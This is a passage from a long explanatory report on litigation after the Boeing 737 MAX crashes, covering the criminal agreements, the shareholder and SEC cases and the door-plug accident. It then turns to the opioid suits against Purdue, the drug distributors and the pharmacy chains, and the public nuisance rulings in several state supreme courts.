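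Whether the families who settled received too little is harder to judge. Nader guessed that the total would come to about a tenth of a planned $20 billion share buyback, or roughly $13 million for each victim. The three juries awarded at least twice that. But his figure was a guess, and the families who settled early had their money years before any jury reached a verdict. (They also had a share of a separate fund for crash victims that was part of Boeing's criminal settlement.)

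### What the families who went to trial wanted

Naoise Connolly Ryan, Mick Ryan's widow, turned down settlement offers. Her lawyer said she wanted "accountability and justice from a jury" rather than a payment directly from the company. *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker* (Corry, 2026) reports that the family had earlier received a voluntary payment from Boeing and donated it to an aviation safety foundation. At the trial, which lasted about 10 days, she heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time, and she felt vindicated by the outcome (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). But the jury's task was to set a sum, so she did not get its judgment on Boeing's conduct.

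Stumo's parents were one of the two families who refused to sign in 2021, and they pursued punitive damages against Boeing executives and suppliers. The court dismissed those claims, and the jury in May 2026 considered only compensation, not fault. After the verdict, their lawyers said they would appeal the dismissal.

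## What did prosecutors, shareholders and regulators add to the crash suits?

The juries in Chicago never had to decide whether anyone at Boeing had behaved badly, but other cases raised that question. Federal prosecutors charged the company with a crime, and shareholders sued its directors for neglecting safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, accused Boeing of misleading them. Boeing settled all of these cases without a trial.

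### The crime Boeing admitted

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day they agreed to put the case on hold for three years and then drop it if Boeing kept its promises. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing had to pay $2.51 billion:

- $1.77 billion to airlines that had lost money while the MAX was grounded
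- $500 million to the families, or about $1.4 million for each of the 346 dead
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty

The penalty was less than a tenth of the announced total, and Boeing could count money it had already paid the airlines toward the largest part.

The charge was much narrower than the families' suits. One group at the FAA decided whether the MAX was safe to fly, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training its pilots needed. Boeing told the training group in 2015 that MCAS could activate only in an extreme high-speed turn, which passenger flights don't make. When Boeing later redesigned MCAS to work at low speeds too, it told the FAA's safety staff but not the training group.

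In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovered the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two men then deliberately kept the information from the training group, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). The charge therefore covered deceit about training but not the design of MCAS.

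Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, which the company estimated at $243.6 million. Sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that amount, and prosecutors chose the minimum. A fine that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent, since a company that expects to go unpunished some of the time still profits from lying on average. But Boeing could not pass the fine on to an insurer.

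The confession came ten months before Boeing accepted liability in the Ethiopian cases, and it probably made that decision easier. It helped the failure-to-warn claims more than the design claims. But prosecutors also wrote in it that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, which Boeing could have quoted to a jury considering punitive damages. Prosecutors put only one person on trial, the technical pilot. He argued that he was a scapegoat for wider failures in Boeing's culture, and the jury acquitted him.

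### The families as crime victims

The families had no say in the 2021 agreement. In February 2020 the Justice Department wrongly told a representative of the Ethiopian victims' families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later blamed an internal miscommunication, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims the right to confer with prosecutors and to be told about a deal in good time, but prosecutors had assumed that the dead passengers were not victims of the crime the agreement covered.

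Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas disagreed in 2022. He accepted that Boeing's deception had kept the FAA from requiring simulator training on how to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, according to the University of Utah College of Law's *Cassell wins two federal court rulings in Boeing crash case*. With that training, the pilots could have coped. The causal link was not obvious, because the FAA sets training for US airlines and neither plane belonged to one, so the families needed expert witnesses to prove it. O'Connor found that the deaths were "a reasonably foreseeable consequence" of the conspiracy, as quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Paul Cassell on Boeing Jeffrey Epstein and Remedies for Not Conferring*.

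O'Connor's reasoning closely resembles the causation test in a negligence suit, but it gave the families a right to be heard rather than damages. Boeing had to appear for an arraignment in January 2023, where it pleaded not guilty even though it had already admitted the facts behind the charge. The next month he ruled that prosecutors had violated the families' rights, though not in bad faith, and that he had no power to rewrite the agreement.

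### From a broken agreement to no prosecution

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024) reported the main sums. The table compares that deal with the agreements before and after it.

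| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty plea | No | Yes, with three years' probation | No |
| New penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New money for families | $500 million | Left to the court | $444.5 million |
| Minimum spending on compliance and safety | None set | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside oversight | None, but Boeing reported to prosecutors | Independent monitor chosen by prosecutors | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

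O'Connor rejected the plea deal in an *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024). He objected to a clause under which prosecutors would choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion", because he thought it would lead them to consider race. He also objected that he could not make Boeing's compliance with the monitor's advice a condition of probation. Many families had opposed the deal as too weak, but its rejection led to a weaker one.

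The 2025 agreement included no guilty plea and no monitor. Prosecutors can normally make such an agreement without a judge's approval, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, pointed out, but here they still needed O'Connor's permission to drop the existing charge. He reluctantly gave it in November 2025. In his dismissal order, he called the government's worry about losing at trial "unserious" because the government held a signed confession, and he agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not do enough to protect the flying public. But appeals courts had held that a judge may refuse only if prosecutors act in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe. Some other families supported the agreement.

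The families who opposed it appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing had broken that agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the merits of the dismissal. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had rejected the families' 2023 challenge as too early. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its decision took effect in June, according to the timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement during its two-year term.

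The families did get more money from two funds, which *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) puts at $944.5 million in total, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Every victim's estate receives an equal share of the second fund, so the Lion Air families, whose civil claims the Death on the High Seas Act had limited, get as much from it as the Ethiopian Airlines families. Boeing also promised not to use these payments to block anyone's other claims.

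### The directors' duty to watch over safety

Boeing's shareholders instead complained that the board had let the company harm itself. Pension funds brought a derivative suit in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company.

Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Claims under it usually fail because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgment. But in 2019 Delaware's supreme court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court held that a board must try to monitor the risks most central to its business,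 which for Blue Bell meant food safety.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied that decision to Boeing in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The shareholders alleged that before the crashes no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not regularly discuss safety, and managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to directors. They also alleged that after the Lion Air crash, directors treated it mainly as a public-relations problem and accepted management's assurances. Boeing often dealt with the FAA, but Zurn held that complying with a regulator did not replace the board's own monitoring.

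The shareholders could be this specific because Delaware law lets them inspect a company's records before they sue. They read the board's minutes and pointed to what was missing. Zurn had to assume their allegations were true, so her ruling did not establish that the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors settled two months later, without admitting wrongdoing.

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson whom employees doing certification work for the FAA could approach with concerns. It also agreed to publish an annual safety report and to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate. It had already split those two jobs in October 2019, so that term only made an existing change harder to undo.

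### The SEC penalty and the 2020 law

In September 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's case, and Muilenburg, its former chief executive, paid $1 million. Neither admitted or denied the findings. According to the SEC, Boeing had assured the public after the Lion Air crash that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified MCAS as a safety issue and the company was redesigning it. That would have been useful evidence for the families of people killed in the second crash. But the penalties were for misleading investors, and the SEC set up a fund for those investors.

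Congress had changed the rules for new planes in December 2020, before any of these cases ended. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual company employees who certify work on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. These rules closely address what went wrong with MCAS. The crashes and the House investigation did more than the suits to bring about the law, although some bereaved families lobbied hard for it.

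### Did Boeing become safer?

The Alaska Airlines accident is the best available test, though an imperfect one. The plane was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its workers, and said that weak FAA supervision had contributed.

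The accident came from a manufacturing defect in one plane, whereas every MAX had the flawed version of MCAS. So it shows little about whether Boeing had become better at designing planes or more honest with the FAA. But it is strong evidence that five years of suits, penalties and promises had not made Boeing careful in general.

Prosecutors attached their reasons for finding a breach to the 2025 agreement, and these match the accident well. Boeing had received numerous reports that workers were breaking its rules on recording removed parts, and hundreds of reports of problems with the stamps that certify finished work. Prosecutors also accused senior executives of putting moving planes through the factory ahead of reducing out-of-order work. But they credited Boeing with improving its rules and training for dealing with regulators. So Boeing seems to have fixed roughly the problems it had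 been charged over, while neglecting its factories.

Boeing did not endorse these findings and hinted to O'Connor that it had arguments against them. The families told him that the accident had forced prosecutors to act. If they were right, three years of reports to the Justice Department had not exposed the problem.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of its staff on safety culture. It also found that managers could still retaliate against employees who did certification work for the FAA. One of the law's main requirements was that manufacturers adopt a formal system for managing safety risks, but the FAA did not finish the rule until April 2024. Boeing had already started a voluntary system.

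The MCAS repair is the clearest safety improvement, and regulators deserve most of the credit for it. They grounded the MAX for 20 months and let it fly again only after what NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* called significant safety upgrades. The grounding also cost Boeing far more than the penalties did. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at $18.6 billion, not counting later losses. The two criminal penalties and the SEC's fine total $687 million, less than 4 percent of that. Adding Nader's guess of about $2 billion for the crash settlements would bring the total to about $2.7 billion. After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, which directly reduced the incentive to rush.

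The lawsuits' clearest contribution came through the shareholder settlement, which produced the ombudsperson and the annual safety report. There is no good evidence that either has prevented an accident. It is harder to tell whether the lawsuits led to other reforms. By January 2021 Boeing had created a board safety committee and made all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. It made these changes while the MAX was grounded, airlines were canceling orders, Congress and prosecutors were investigating, and hundreds of relatives were suing. Any of these could have been the reason, and there is no similar company that faced the grounding without the lawsuits to compare Boeing with.

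Passengers from the Alaska flight have also sued. More than a dozen of their cases are in Washington state court, where a retired judge is overseeing the exchange of evidence, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*.

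## How did plaintiffs build the opioid cases after the first ones failed?

The passengers on the two 737 MAX flights had done nothing to cause the crashes, but people who sued over opioids had usually taken the drugs themselves, often in ways the label warned against. Purdue Pharma built its defense on that conduct. The defense worked against patients for more than a decade, but much less well against governments that sued over their own costs.

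The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Purdue's painkiller OxyContin in late 1995. The active ingredient, oxycodone, was nearly 80 years old, but the new pill released it slowly, so one pill could contain up to 80 milligrams, eight times as much as the strongest Percocet, an older painkiller. The FDA let Purdue state that slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to abusers, although no clinical trial had shown this. Users found that they could crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. OxyContin's sales rose from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2002, according to *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021), a comparison of the tobacco and opioid suits.

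### Why the patients lost

The first suit was probably one that began in Ohio in April 2001, over the death of Jackie Burton, a 28-year-old mother of two who had overdosed. Her family's lawyer, Joe Hale, faced six or eight Purdue lawyers in court. He dropped the case after 18 months.

By January 2007 plaintiffs had filed more than 1,400 such suits. Most alleged a design defect, a failure to warn and negligence, and few got past the stage where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Judges were reluctant to call a drug's design defective when the FDA had approved it. Warning claims were limited by the learned-intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. Even if that warning was poor, a patient had to prove that a better one would have changed her doctor's decision. In one case the doctor testified that his decision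 had not depended on Purdue's literature, and the claim failed.

Patients' own behavior also made their suits harder to win. Some states bar people from suing over injuries that result from their own crimes, such as forging a prescription. Other plaintiffs had taken several painkillers at once, so they could not easily show which company's drug had harmed them. Purdue attacked plaintiffs personally too, opening one brief to Ohio's supreme court with the sentence "Ms. Howland is a convicted felon."

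Patients tried to spread the cost of suing by bringing class actions, but courts generally refused to let these proceed because doctors had prescribed the drug for different reasons and patients had taken it in different ways. One judge called a proposed class "riddled with individual issues".

In December 2003 Purdue issued a press release headlined "65-0", its record in these cases. Engstrom and Rabin knew of no individual who had ever beaten the company at trial or even defeated its motion for judgment before trial. The main exception came in 2007, when Purdue paid $75 million in a confidential settlement with about 5,000 clients of one New York law firm, an average of $15,000 each before fees. The firm had spent millions of dollars and assigned two dozen lawyers and staff to the case, and a criminal investigation was also putting pressure on Purdue. The firm's clients faced much the same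 legal obstacles as other plaintiffs, so money was probably a large part of why the others lost. Purdue reportedly spent $400 million fighting OxyContin suits between 2001 and 2006.

### The 2007 guilty plea

That criminal investigation ended in May 2007, when Purdue pleaded guilty to a felony and agreed to pay more than $600 million. It admitted it had falsely promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and agreed to pay over $34 million, which the company reportedly covered.

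The plea proved that Purdue had lied, but an individual patient still had to show that her doctor had believed the lie and would otherwise have prescribed something else.

Some states had already sued on their own behalf. West Virginia sued in June 2001, partly to recover medical costs it had paid, and settled for $10 million in 2004. Another 26 states and the District of Columbia then made similar claims, which Purdue settled for $19.5 million in the month of its guilty plea. That was about $720,000 for each government, and less than three days of OxyContin sales at the 2009 rate. Kentucky sued later that year and got $24 million in 2015, but its attorney general had to destroy the state's copies of Purdue's documents, so later plaintiffs could not use those copies.

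### What changed when governments sued

A much larger wave of suits began in 2014, when Chicago sued several manufacturers. In 2015 Mississippi became the first state to join, and thousands of cities, counties and tribes followed. They sought to recover the costs of addiction, including medical treatment, policing and foster care.

Mississippi had also been the first state to sue the tobacco companies, in 1994, and its attorney general at the time, Mike Moore, often pointed out that a state had never smoked. Similarly, a county suing Purdue had not crushed pills or forged prescriptions, so defenses based on a patient's misuse lost most of their force, and Purdue could not attack the plaintiff's character in front of a jury.

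Causation also became easier to prove when counties sued instead of patients. A county can compare prescriptions, shipments and deaths across a whole population over many years, whereas a patient has to prove what one doctor would have done with honest information. The county doesn't need to know which residents would have become addicted anyway, as long as it can show that the companies' conduct increased the number of people addicted.

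Despite such statistics, the companies could still blame drug dealers, because by 2016 illegal fentanyl was the leading cause of overdose deaths. Plaintiffs could answer with an estimate from the American Society of Addiction Medicine that four in five heroin users had started with prescription pills, though this doesn't mean that most people who took the pills went on to heroin. In a survey of people who had misused prescription painkillers, more than half had got them free from a friend or relative. The companies could say that those friends and relatives broke the causal chain, but such sharing would also be expected if far more pills were in circulation than patients needed.

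Lemann (2025), in *The Opioid Litigation's Challenge for Tort Theory*, argued that no single theory of tort law explains why individuals lost and governments mostly won. If tort law is about one person wronging another, the patients' defeats make some sense, because they lost under rules about personal responsibility and fault. But then it is hard to see why a county should win, since the companies wronged it only indirectly. If tort law aims to reduce harm, the government suits look right, because they make companies pay for damage their sales do to others, but the patients should have won too. In a 2024 draft, Lemann suggested that courts might have been looking for whoever could have prevented the overuse most cheaply.

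Engstrom and Rabin's explanation is more practical. They think juries and judges blamed people with addictions for their own condition, and that individual plaintiffs couldn't afford to fight Purdue. Governments largely avoided both problems. Their explanation fits the $75 million settlement better than Lemann's statement that the individuals "all lost", although he is right about the cases that courts decided.

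### Deceptive marketing

The new suits made different accusations against different parts of the supply chain. Against manufacturers, the main one was deceptive marketing, and the argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The companies told doctors that opioids were safer and less addictive than they really were.
2. Doctors believed this and prescribed more opioids, to more patients and for longer.
3. More people became addicted or died.
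4. Governments paid for much of the damage.

Purdue's drugs had reached patients through their doctors, which weakened the patients' suits. In the later suits, the doctors' role supported the claim because the companies had deceived them.

Purdue's guilty plea was strong evidence for the first step, but only for its own conduct up to mid-2001. Plaintiffs needed separate evidence against Johnson & Johnson, Teva, Endo and others. They had good reason to look for it, because Purdue made only about 3 percent of the opioids prescribed from 2006 to 2012, though its share of the harm may have been larger because its pills were unusually strong. At the Oklahoma trial in 2019, the judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors about the safety of opioids for chronic pain, but the state's supreme court later overturned the judgment.

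In *The Current State Of Opioid Litigation*, Ausness reviewed the legal theories that governments based on these facts, including fraud, public nuisance and negligent marketing. Negligent marketing means selling a product in a way that makes it much more likely that unsuitable buyers will get it and hurt themselves or others. Governments alleged, for instance, that manufacturers had targeted veterans and the elderly. Ausness noted that plaintiffs' lawyers usually plead as many theories as they can in the hope that at least one survives.

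Some states also sued members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, starting with Massachusetts in June 2018. Owners and directors are not liable for a company's wrongs merely because of their position, so Massachusetts had to allege that family members had personally directed the deception. It published internal emails to support this. In one, from 2001, Richard Sackler wrote, "We have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible." Purdue's bankruptcy in September 2019 interrupted these suits.

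### The duty to stop suspicious orders

Distributors buy drugs from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), dominate the business. Governments relied mainly on a theory based on the Controlled Substances Act against them, because they had not promoted opioids to doctors as the manufacturers had.

Under that law, everyone who makes, ships or dispenses opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and guard against diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. A distributor must run a system to detect suspicious orders, which include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a pharmacy's normal pattern. It must report these orders to the DEA and stop them, or at least investigate them before shipping.

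The cities and counties used alleged violations of this law as evidence for their negligence and public nuisance claims, which required them to prove that the distributors had behaved unreasonably. In some states, breaking a safety statute is enough to prove carelessness. But Ausness pointed out that the companies could reply that Congress had not written this law to protect local governments' budgets.

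Governments made similar claims against pharmacy chains such as Walgreens, CVS and Walmart. They alleged that the chains had also ignored signs that individual customers wanted opioids for illegal use. Walgreens alone handled about one in five of the oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped to US pharmacies from 2006 to 2012.

### The shipment database

To use this theory, a county had to know who had shipped what to whom. The DEA already had this information in a database called ARCOS, because companies must report every sale of drugs like oxycodone. A 2018 congressional report found that the agency had not actively used the database to investigate diversion as the epidemic worsened.

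In 2018 Judge Polster, who was handling the federal opioid suits, ordered the DEA to give the data to the plaintiffs' lawyers but kept it from the public. The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper publisher went to court for access, and in July 2019 obtained the records for 2006 to 2012. These covered 76 billion pills, or about 36 a year for every American.

The data helped plaintiffs choose defendants and quantify their claims. The companies could also use it to argue that the DEA had known about the shipments and let them continue.

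### Cabell County, West Virginia

Cabell County and its main city, Huntington, sued the three big distributors in 2017. They accused the distributors of shipping 81 million pills there in eight years. The city and county together have about 100,000 people, according to the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court's order in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (2024). That comes to about 100 pills a year for every resident, nearly three times the national average.

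A figure like that is alarming, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. Pharmacies in Huntington may have served patients from other counties, and some places have more people in pain than others. So the plaintiffs had to show that the distributors had mishandled particular orders.

Each distributor set a monthly limit for each pharmacy and held any order that reached it. The limits were generous. AmerisourceBergen set its limit at three times a pharmacy's monthly average over the previous four months, so a pharmacy that normally bought 10,000 pills a month could order almost 30,000 without setting off a review. If the company recalculated the limit every month, a pharmacy that kept ordering just under it could order nearly 45,000 the next month and about 71,000 the month after.

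Even when orders exceeded the limit, AmerisourceBergen seldom reported them. The Fourth Circuit's *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025) describes one pharmacy in the county that exceeded its limit 775 times between 2007 and 2011. AmerisourceBergen reported 16 of those orders to the DEA. The distributors also often raised the limit when a pharmacy came close to it. AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's "primary business", and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying them. Some McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic".

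The harm in the county was clear. By 2017, more than one in ten residents were or had been addicted to opioids. The rate of fatal overdoses rose from 16.6 per 100,000 people in 2001 to 213.9 in 2017. The county and city asked for a 15-year, $2.5 billion plan of prevention and treatment.

The distributors had a respectable defense. They had shown their monitoring systems to the DEA, which did not object to the design, and they employed large compliance teams. An order that exceeds a limit also isn't necessarily suspicious. Cencora said distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying needed medicines and preventing diversion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling*. Judge David Faber, who heard the case without a jury, ruled for the distributors in 2022. He rejected the formulas for better limits from the plaintiffs' expert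 and found that the companies had blocked every suspicious order they identified.

That finding is weak because it depends on the word "identified", and a company that keeps raising its limits will identify very few suspicious orders. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit threw out Faber's judgment and sent the case back to the trial court. It held that he had, among other errors, misread the federal duty, which requires distributors to examine individual orders from pharmacies.

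### The federal cases before Judge Polster

The opioid MDL began in December 2017 with about 200 suits, and by 2020 Polster was overseeing about 2,700. Most states stayed out and sued in their own courts, since companies generally can't move a state's suit from those courts to federal court when the state is suing on behalf of its people.

Polster chose a few cases as bellwethers and told the parties to simplify them. As a result, Cabell County and Huntington pursued a single claim, public nuisance, against only three companies. Two Ohio counties, Summit and Cuyahoga, were due to go to trial first, but most of the defendants settled with them just before it began in October 2019.

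Polster also said openly that he wanted a quick national settlement. Several companies tried to have him removed for this reason and failed. A more serious obstacle was that only about a tenth of the local governments that could sue had done so, so a company that settled with all of the existing plaintiffs could still face thousands of new suits. Polster approved a new kind of class, a "negotiation class" of cities and counties that would exist only to bargain with the companies, but an appeals court ruled in September 2020 that federal rules did not allow it.

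### Hired lawyers and their critics

Most counties could not have paid for the litigation themselves, so they hired private firms on contingency, meaning the lawyers cover the costs and take a share of whatever they win. States had used the same arrangement against the tobacco companies, and some of the same lawyers, including Joe Rice and Mike Moore, later led the opioid suits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform's *Municipality Litigation* (2025) criticized this arrangement, saying that law firms recruit cities as clients, bring novel claims against rich companies and rely on the number of suits to force settlements. A lawyer paid a percentage of the recovery also has a reason to prefer cash, even when the public would gain more from a change in the company's conduct. Fees also varied widely. Harris County, Texas, agreed to pay 35 percent, more than double Dallas County's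 rate. The Chamber represents companies that face such suits, but the concern about fees is fair.

Critics also object that these suits let courts and private lawyers do the work of legislators. *Pragmatic Conceptualism, Public Nuisance, and the American Opioid Litigation* (Zipursky, 2026) accepted that there may be strong reasons to make the opioid companies pay, but concluded that courts should not invent regulations after the fact or pick certain companies to cover broad public health costs.

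Kendrick answered such criticism by arguing that public nuisance is most useful where regulation has failed. The opioid record supports this claim. The DEA allowed a dramatic increase in oxycodone production between 2003 and 2013, and the FDA approved 27 new opioids between 2009 and 2015. The objection about after-the-fact regulation is weaker against the distributors, since their duty to report suspicious orders was decades old. It is stronger against the remedy, because the distributors had no statutory notice that they might owe one county $2.5 billion for treatment and prevention.

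The method also did little for the people who had sued first. A county that wins money for treatment programs does not owe any of it to Jackie Burton's children, for example. Engstrom and Rabin observed that when governments sue in place of victims, the suits may deter companies but cannot compensate the victims.

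## Did the public nuisance claim hold up in court?

Public nuisance was the central claim in the government opioid suits, and it has done badly in the highest state courts. Rulings in Oklahoma, Ohio and Maryland removed the legal basis for three judgments totaling almost $1.3 billion. In West Virginia, by contrast, the companies won at trial but lost on appeal.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Trial court | Later |
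| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oklahoma | Johnson & Johnson | $465 million (2019) | State supreme court reversed, 5–1 (2021) |
| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia | McKesson, Cardinal Health, AmerisourceBergen | Companies won (2022) | Fourth Circuit threw out the judgment and sent the case back (2025) |
| Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio | CVS, Walgreens, Walmart | About $650 million (2022) | State supreme court held that Ohio law bars such claims (2024) |
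| San Francisco | Walgreens | Walgreens liable (2022) | Settled for about $230 million (2023) |
| Baltimore | McKesson, AmerisourceBergen | $266 million from a jury (2024), which the judge reduced | State supreme court vacated the judgment (2026) |

Maryland's supreme court vacated Baltimore's opioid public nuisance award, which then stood at $152 million, in April 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict*, 2026).

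Ohio's ruling depended on a statute rather than on public nuisance law in general. According to Andrews (2026), in *Public Nuisance & the First Amendment*, a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, the state's supreme court let Cincinnati bring a nuisance claim against gun makers in 2002, and legislators responded by amending the product liability act to abolish such claims. In December 2024 the court held that the act also covered opioid claims. The ruling therefore offers little guidance to a county in another state unless that state's legislature has passed a similar law.

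In *Cabell County Commission v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, Judge Keenan (2025) predicted that West Virginia's supreme court would allow opioid distribution to be treated as a public nuisance. The Fourth Circuit had put the question to that court, which declined in 2025 to answer because the parties still disputed the facts. Keenan based her prediction on West Virginia's broad definition of public nuisance and on several state trial judges' decisions to allow opioid claims. She also cited the state supreme court's choice not to narrow the definition when it had the chance, but this is weak support because the court had decided nothing either way. *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* (Alexander, 2025), a defense lawyer's critique, emphasizes that federal courts should not create new state-law claims without guidance from the state's highest court. If West Virginia's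 supreme court ever rejects the claim, its ruling will override Keenan's prediction.

### Is public health a public right?

A public right is one that people hold in common, such as the right to use a road, whereas the right not to be cheated or carelessly injured belongs to each person separately. A truck blocking the only bridge into town interferes with a public right even if nobody gets hurt. If 10,000 people in the town become addicted to painkillers, a court could treat their addictions as one public harm or as 10,000 private harms.

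*Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland* (Booth, 2026) arose from the county's suit against pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription-drug plans for insurers. Writing for the majority of Maryland's supreme court, Justice Booth rejected the companies' argument that a public nuisance must involve land. But she saw the rights at stake as private and refused to recognize a public right to be free from the effects of other people's misuse of a lawful product. She worried about where such a right would end, since a county could then sue restaurant chains because fast food contributes to obesity. She relied partly on a 2004 Illinois decision about guns, in which the court pointed out that the same reasoning would make brewers liable for drunk driving. Oklahoma's supreme court had reasoned similarly in 2021.

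Keenan treated public health as a public right, and her strongest evidence concerned people who had never taken an opioid. In Cabell County, the number of children in foster care had doubled. At times, up to 10 percent of the babies born at one hospital suffered from drug withdrawal. Crime and infectious disease had risen, and property values had fallen. Product liability law does little for most of these people because it compensates individuals a product has injured. This is a good reason to want another kind of claim, but it doesn't fully answer Booth, since obesity also burdens people who never eat fast food.

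Justice Killough agreed with Booth about the result but thought her rule was too broad. In his view, nuisance law can protect health, but only when the harm reaches the public at large or everyone who comes into contact with the nuisance. Contaminated drinking water meets that test. Opioids do not, because they help many of the patients who take them and the strain on hospitals and police is indirect. He gave the example of a company that puts an approved ingredient into school lunches although it knows, or should know, that the ingredient is toxic. The majority's rule would arguably block a county's suit, while his would allow it. He also suggested that a social media company whose own research showed that its algorithm harmed teenagers could be a harder case, a question that has since come up in New Mexico's suit against Meta.

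Killough's test is easier to apply than the other two, but it fits some old cases badly. Maryland courts have long treated brothels as public nuisances, even though a brothel doesn't harm everyone who comes into contact with it.

### Does the seller have to control the product?

The Oklahoma court also objected that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills after selling them. The pills passed through several other companies before reaching patients, and Johnson & Johnson could not get them back. In the older cases, the defendant usually controlled the source of the problem and could obey an order to remove it. The court feared that if control were not required, a manufacturer could be liable forever for anything it had sold, because the usual deadlines for suing would not apply.

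Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the companies' own conduct, which the companies controlled. Johnson & Johnson decided what to tell doctors. A distributor decides whether to ship an order, and a pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription. This argument is stronger against companies closer to the patient, so plaintiffs had a better case against Walgreens than against Johnson & Johnson.

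But control doesn't explain why the courts split. Keenan did not list it as something a plaintiff must prove in West Virginia. Booth ruled against the county even though some of the defendants were pharmacies, which hand the pills to patients.

### Can a lawful sale be unreasonable?

Opioids are legal medicines, and the companies had licenses to sell them. In West Virginia, a plaintiff can still prove that a company behaved unreasonably by showing that it broke a law. If it didn't, the judge decides whether its conduct was unreasonable by weighing its usefulness against the harm and how easily the company could have avoided that harm.

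Judge Faber, who tried the Huntington case, went straight to the weighing because he thought the distributors had complied with the Controlled Substances Act. Keenan held that he had misread the act, so he had to start again. She pointed to evidence he had mostly passed over. An AmerisourceBergen employee had warned pharmacies close to their monthly limits so that they could ask for an increase and keep "a bunch of orders" from going to the DEA. McKesson appeared to have raised one pharmacy's limit by about 30 percent because it was marketing its opioid business aggressively to doctors. But Keenan conceded that raising the limits did not explicitly violate any DEA rule, so the distributors could still win on this point.

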